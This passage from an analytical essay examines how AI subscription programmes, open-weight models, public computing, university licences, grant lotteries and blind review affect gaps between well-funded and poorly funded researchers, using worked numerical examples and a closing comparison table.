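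A Plus seat helps most if Tomas has been using a free account, because it includes GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's agent tools. It helps less if he needs long agent runs. Most participants may not have needed more than Plus, but a bigger budget makes a difference for the minority who did. In OpenAI's figures from just before the launch, nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for everyone else.

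### A lottery and a queue

A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, whether they applied on the first day or the last. A queue favours people who hear about the offer early, probably because they have an active research office or well-informed colleagues. Suppose 100,000 researchers want 50,000 grants, and 40,000 of them work at universities that pass on the announcement the same morning. If those 40,000 all apply before anyone else, they all get grants, and the other 60,000 each have a 17% chance of getting one of the remaining 10,000. A lottery would give everyone a 50% chance.

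The order of applications doesn't matter if there are enough grants for everybody. The summer round drew 13,000 applications in less than two weeks, and the November round has nearly four times as many grants as the summer round had applications, so Tomas may still get one if he hears about it late. But OpenAI promised to send activation instructions to eligible people on its waiting list before applications opened, which put researchers who had known about the programme since August ahead of those who heard in November.

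Under either rule, many researchers cannot apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the November round to faculty and postdocs in supported countries who have published in the past three years in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering. This excludes economists, historians and researchers without an academic post. Doctoral students can join only as someone else's collaborator. Recipients can now invite collaborators from other universities, which the July rules did not allow. Tomas could gain access this way if he knows a recipient, so the change helps people with contacts most.

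The new seats also expire after at most 12 months. In the two-lab model, the benefit of one year of help fades once the help ends, so free seats would have to continue for years to shrink an established gap.

### The lottery as an experiment

The summer lottery could serve as a randomised experiment because chance decides which applicants get seats. Most studies of AI and science lack this randomisation. Investigators could compare the later papers, grants and jobs of winners and losers, counting every winner whether or not they used the seat.

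The groups are large enough to detect fairly small effects. If each winning team had five seats, there were about 2,000 winning teams and up to 11,000 losing ones. If applicants publish two papers a year on average, with a standard deviation of three, comparing one applicant per team would have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in output. If 20% of applicants normally win a particular grant, the same comparison could detect a rise to about 23%.

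Some applicants who lost will have bought their own subscriptions, so the experiment would measure the effect of a free Pro seat, not of having any AI. Since November, those who lost have also been able to apply for Plus. From then on, the experiment would compare an early, generous seat with a later, smaller one, which is close to the difference between Ines and Tomas. Investigators could also check whether winning helped junior researchers, or those at less prestigious universities, more. To test for compounding, they would have to wait until some winners had received grants because of their seats, then see whether they used the money to buy more AI and whether that raised their output again.

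OpenAI is well placed to do this because it has the list of applicants, and its terms allow it to combine application data with public data, such as publication records, to study how people use ChatGPT. The study it published in November covered only people who had received seats.

### What participants said

For that study, Liao and colleagues classified messages from the 1,819 participants and surveyed 251 of them. The respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI as without it, at the same quality (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). They thought coding would have taken nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026). About 45% said having to check or correct the answers limited their value.

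These figures could be consistent with the seven hours a week that scientists reported saving in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, though they look much larger. A scientist who spends eight hours a week on AI-assisted work that would take 15 hours without AI saves seven hours, and the speed-up is about 1.9 times.

Both are self-estimates, however, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Everyone in the survey had joined a programme for people who wanted to use ChatGPT, and Liao and colleagues all work for OpenAI or are paid by it. The most quoted result came from a hypothetical question. Asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, 97.6% of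 250 respondents thought AI would bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

Even if the estimates were accurate, we would learn little from them about the gap between Ines and Tomas. If AI makes both of them 1.9 times as fast, the ratio of their speeds stays the same. The study compares scientists by field and age, but neither is a good measure of how much money or reputation they had before they got a seat.

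### Seats and credits from other companies

Anthropic offers Claude seats to whole laboratories. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced 10,000 seats, and only a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, can sign up. A group can have up to 25 seats for a year, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. Standard seats are free. Premium seats, with five times the usage, cost $15 a month instead of the usual $100 listed in the University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*. A group of ten on premium seats saves $10,200 a year.

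Under Anthropic's rule, a group of 25 can get 25 seats and a group of two can get only two, whereas OpenAI gives each recipient three. Postdocs can apply to OpenAI themselves, but under Anthropic's rule they depend on a group leader who may not apply.

Neither company's seats remove the advantage of a large budget. Anthropic's plan includes credit for paying by the token, but only up to $500 a month for the whole group, enough for about five of the $100 agent runs in the earlier example. Beyond its allowance, a group pays Anthropic's standard rates. The discount therefore covers the part of AI use where researchers already had fairly equal access, and Ines can still use a larger grant to buy more agent time. Biologists and chemists on the plan also cannot use the stronger Fable models for their professional work.

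For larger projects, Anthropic awards up to $50,000 in credits, which would pay for about twelve nights of forty agent runs each. It judges these applications on merit, so the credits may go mostly to researchers with strong records. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 funders, institutions and research groups that have joined the programme. If any of them scores applications and funds those above a cutoff, comparing applicants just above and just below it could show how much the credits help a career.

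Google's support is more scattered. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million of tokens and cloud credits to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to double the pace of American discovery within a decade. Other academics can apply for up to $5,000 in cloud credits. Google also offers students a free year of Gemini. According to Tom's Guide's *Google is giving students a free year of Gemini Pro*, students in the United States get the Pro plan, while those in more than 140 other markets get the smaller Plus plan. Such an offer can narrow the gap between rich and poor students within a country while still giving American students better access than students elsewhere.

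Training is the part of these programmes most likely to affect the use gap. OpenAI offers its participants help from specialists and courses for different levels of experience. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people who had tried ChatGPT once were still using it more than other participants two months later, so even a short introduction can change habits. Learning to catch a model's mistakes probably takes much longer.

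### Open-weight models and falling prices

Tomas can download an open-weight model without having to qualify for access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lag for a particular kind of research could be shorter or longer than either figure.

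With the earlier figures in the two-lab model, a three-month lag eventually gives Ines a 28% lead, and a seven-month lag gives her a 79% lead. A short lag matters more in races for priority. In the earlier example of a problem that needs the newest model, she finishes first about 70% of the time with a three-month head start.

These lags are also measured only against closed models that the public can buy. If Ines works at an AI company and uses its internal models, her lead is larger than Raschka's figure. Tomas would also have to pay for chips to run a model he downloads. He can instead rent an open model by the token from a hosting company, and prices have been falling, but Ines can afford to rent more.

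### Will cheap models catch up?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will eventually come close to matching expensive ones, even if rich developers keep raising their spending (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). They compare a developer that starts with $1,000 of computing for training and multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year with one that never goes above $1,000. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit from better chips and algorithms. The comparison uses each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The researchers assume that loss follows known scaling laws, under which each further improvement takes much more computation than the last.

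A simplified version shows how the gap can grow and then shrink. Suppose chips and algorithms together make each dollar four times as effective every year, and that a tenfold increase in computation always cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about a fifth. If the avoidable loss is 1 at the start, the gap after t years is

4^(−0.1t) − 14.4^(−0.1t)

where 14.4 is 4 times 3.6. The gap is 0.10 after one year, 0.24 after five, 0.18 after ten and 0.06 after twenty. The big spender improves faster at first, but soon has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the cheap model keeps getting better for free. In the MIT simulation, too, the gap peaks after about five years and then narrows, according to Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*.

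The assumption about spending favors the rich developer. In year ten it would spend $366 million, which is realistic, but in year twenty it would spend more than the world economy produces in a year. Its spending would have to slow before then, so the gap would close sooner.

The weaker assumption is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness. As two models converge, a reader needs more and more text to tell them apart, but an agent working through a long task produces a lot of text, and one mistake can spoil the result. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the difference is hard to notice in a single answer. Over 200 steps, though, the first finishes without a mistake 13% of the time and the second 82%.

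Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may not hold for systems that learn from synthetic data or from data chosen during training, because such systems could go beyond imitating people. They add that small differences in performance can have large effects in competition, and races to publish a discovery first are competitions of that kind.

Running many agents could restore the advantage of scale even if everyone had the same model. Gundlach and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from extra computation while a model is working. They are probably right for a single problem, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts with a 5% chance each. But Ines could spread 400 such attempts over forty problems, ten on each, and expect to solve about 16. Tomas, with ten attempts in all, would most likely solve none. Ines's returns would diminish only when she ran out of problems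 worth trying or people to check the answers.

### Public computing

Governments can lend researchers the hardware for open models. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, using computers, data and credits from federal agencies and companies. Reviewers select from proposals by academics, nonprofits and some small firms. By mid-2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. OpenAI's November round offers more than a hundred times as many grants, but a team using the public resource can get far more computing than a Plus subscription includes.

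Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that has 5,448 AI chips and fully opened in July 2025. The government aims to increase the resource's total capacity twentyfold by 2030. By October 2025, the European Union had picked 19 sites for what it calls AI factories, which serve start-ups and small firms as well as scientists.

A public supercomputer can give many research groups a little computing time or a few groups a lot. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. If 10,000 groups shared them equally, each would get about 4,800. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model needs at least nine of these chips, so each group could run it for about 22 days. If only 500 groups shared the machine, each could run the model all year, but the other 9,500 would get nothing. If reviewers pick the 500 by track record, public computing could strengthen existing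 advantages.

Public computers most help people who study or build AI, including safety researchers who need to look inside an open model. They are less helpful to a chemist who wants the best assistant, because developers do not release the weights of their best closed models, and public computers cannot run those models without them. Users also need engineering skill, and a group without it could end up like the lower-ranked universities that joined BITNET and gained nothing measurable.

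### University-wide licences

If Tomas's university bought AI for all its staff, he would not need a grant that covers tokens, a supervisor to apply on his behalf or a place near the front of a queue. UNSW Sydney is providing ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff (Smith, 2026, *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*). Such a licence makes access more equal within a university but may widen the gap between universities, because richer ones can buy licences with higher limits and poorer ones may buy none. A licence can also rule out other help, since Anthropic's plan for scientists is meant for groups whose institutions have no agreement with the company.

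Smith worries most that universities will become dependent on one supplier. Staff build their working methods around a platform, connect it to other systems and store their knowledge in it, so leaving gets harder every year. The free seats could have a similar effect on individual researchers. Outlook Business's *OpenAI's push into research labs explained* describes them as part of a strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in research.

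Lock-in matters for the gap if the chosen supplier falls behind, raises its prices or loses permission to serve a country, as Anthropic did for 19 days in June. Ines's university could afford a second supplier, but Tomas's might have to wait until its contract ended. Smith recommends that universities run their own system for identity, privacy and data, with models from several companies underneath it, and reports that UNSW is developing such a system. Education ministers meeting at UNESCO in September also called for portable data and favoured systems that work together. Smith does not say how much leaving a supplier costs, and a contract with one company may be cheaper for a poor university than a flexible system that needs its own engineers.

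### Changing how rewards are given

A partial lottery for grants acts directly on the returns gap, which all the measures so far do little to change. Reviewers decide which proposals deserve money, and the funder then draws lots among them because it cannot pay for them all. The British Academy does this for its small research grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots for proposals close to the funding line.

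If a funder draws lots among the proposals that pass review, small differences between them no longer decide who gets the money. Suppose 300 proposals pass, the funder can pay for 100, and better AI has raised the scores of half the applicants by half a standard deviation. Ranking the proposals would give that half about 63 grants and the other half 37, while a lottery would give each half 50 on average. Better AI would still help applicants pass review. If it also improved the research plans and not just the prose, the lottery would reject some better projects.

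Lotteries might also make early wins less likely to lead to later ones. Reviewers have little reason to be impressed by a grant won by lottery, and applicants who knew they had lost by chance might be more willing to apply again than the unsuccessful applicants in the Dutch study.

Journals can reduce the effect of fame by hiding authors' names from reviewers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known coauthor. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the coauthor's. Anonymity therefore helps Tomas considerably if Ines is famous, but Zhao and colleagues' study of ICLR suggests that reviewers can often find a preprint with the names on it.

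Anonymous review does not reduce an advantage that comes from better tools. It could even make that advantage more valuable, because a reviewer who cannot see names relies more on the manuscript, and Ines's agents may have improved hers. Models can also be biased towards famous authors, and more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许. Names would therefore also have to be hidden in anything reviewers show to a model.

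Disclosure of resources would keep authors' names on papers but let readers see what each author had to work with. Tumpach attached such a statement to her essay for Proofs and Prompts. She says she has a permanent post outside the country where her family lives, and a temporary position in that country on a competitive scholarship. A hiring committee could use similar statements to compare Ines's six papers, written with $200,000 of agent time, with Tomas's four, written on a free account. But the committee could also take the $200,000 as a sign that other people trust Ines with money.

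Journals might have trouble getting honest statements. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen whom Xu quotes, says that most journals already require authors to declare AI use in their writing, but that very few authors do. Statements about money and posts would also reveal who wrote an anonymous manuscript, so journals would have to withhold them until after review. That would be too late to affect the journal's decision, but hiring committees and researchers who study the access gap could still use them.

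The table sets each measure against the gaps it could affect.

| Measure | Access gap | Use gap | Returns gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free seats | Narrows for eligible academics, up to the usage limits | May narrow through training | Little direct effect |
| Credits awarded on merit | Pay for large agent runs, perhaps mostly for people with strong records | Little effect | Could widen if winners gain prestige |
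| Open-weight models | Cut the lag to months, but running them costs money | Little effect | Improve the odds in slower races |
| Public computing | Narrows for AI research; does not provide the best closed models | Narrows only with technical support | Little direct effect |
| University licences | Narrow within a university, may widen between universities | May narrow through shared support | Little direct effect |
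| Partial grant lotteries | Narrow if grants can pay for AI | No direct effect | Narrow among proposals that pass review |
| Hiding authors' names | No direct effect | No direct effect | Reduces the advantage of fame, not of better tools |
| Resource disclosure | Makes the gap easier to measure | No direct effect | Narrows only if committees allow for it |
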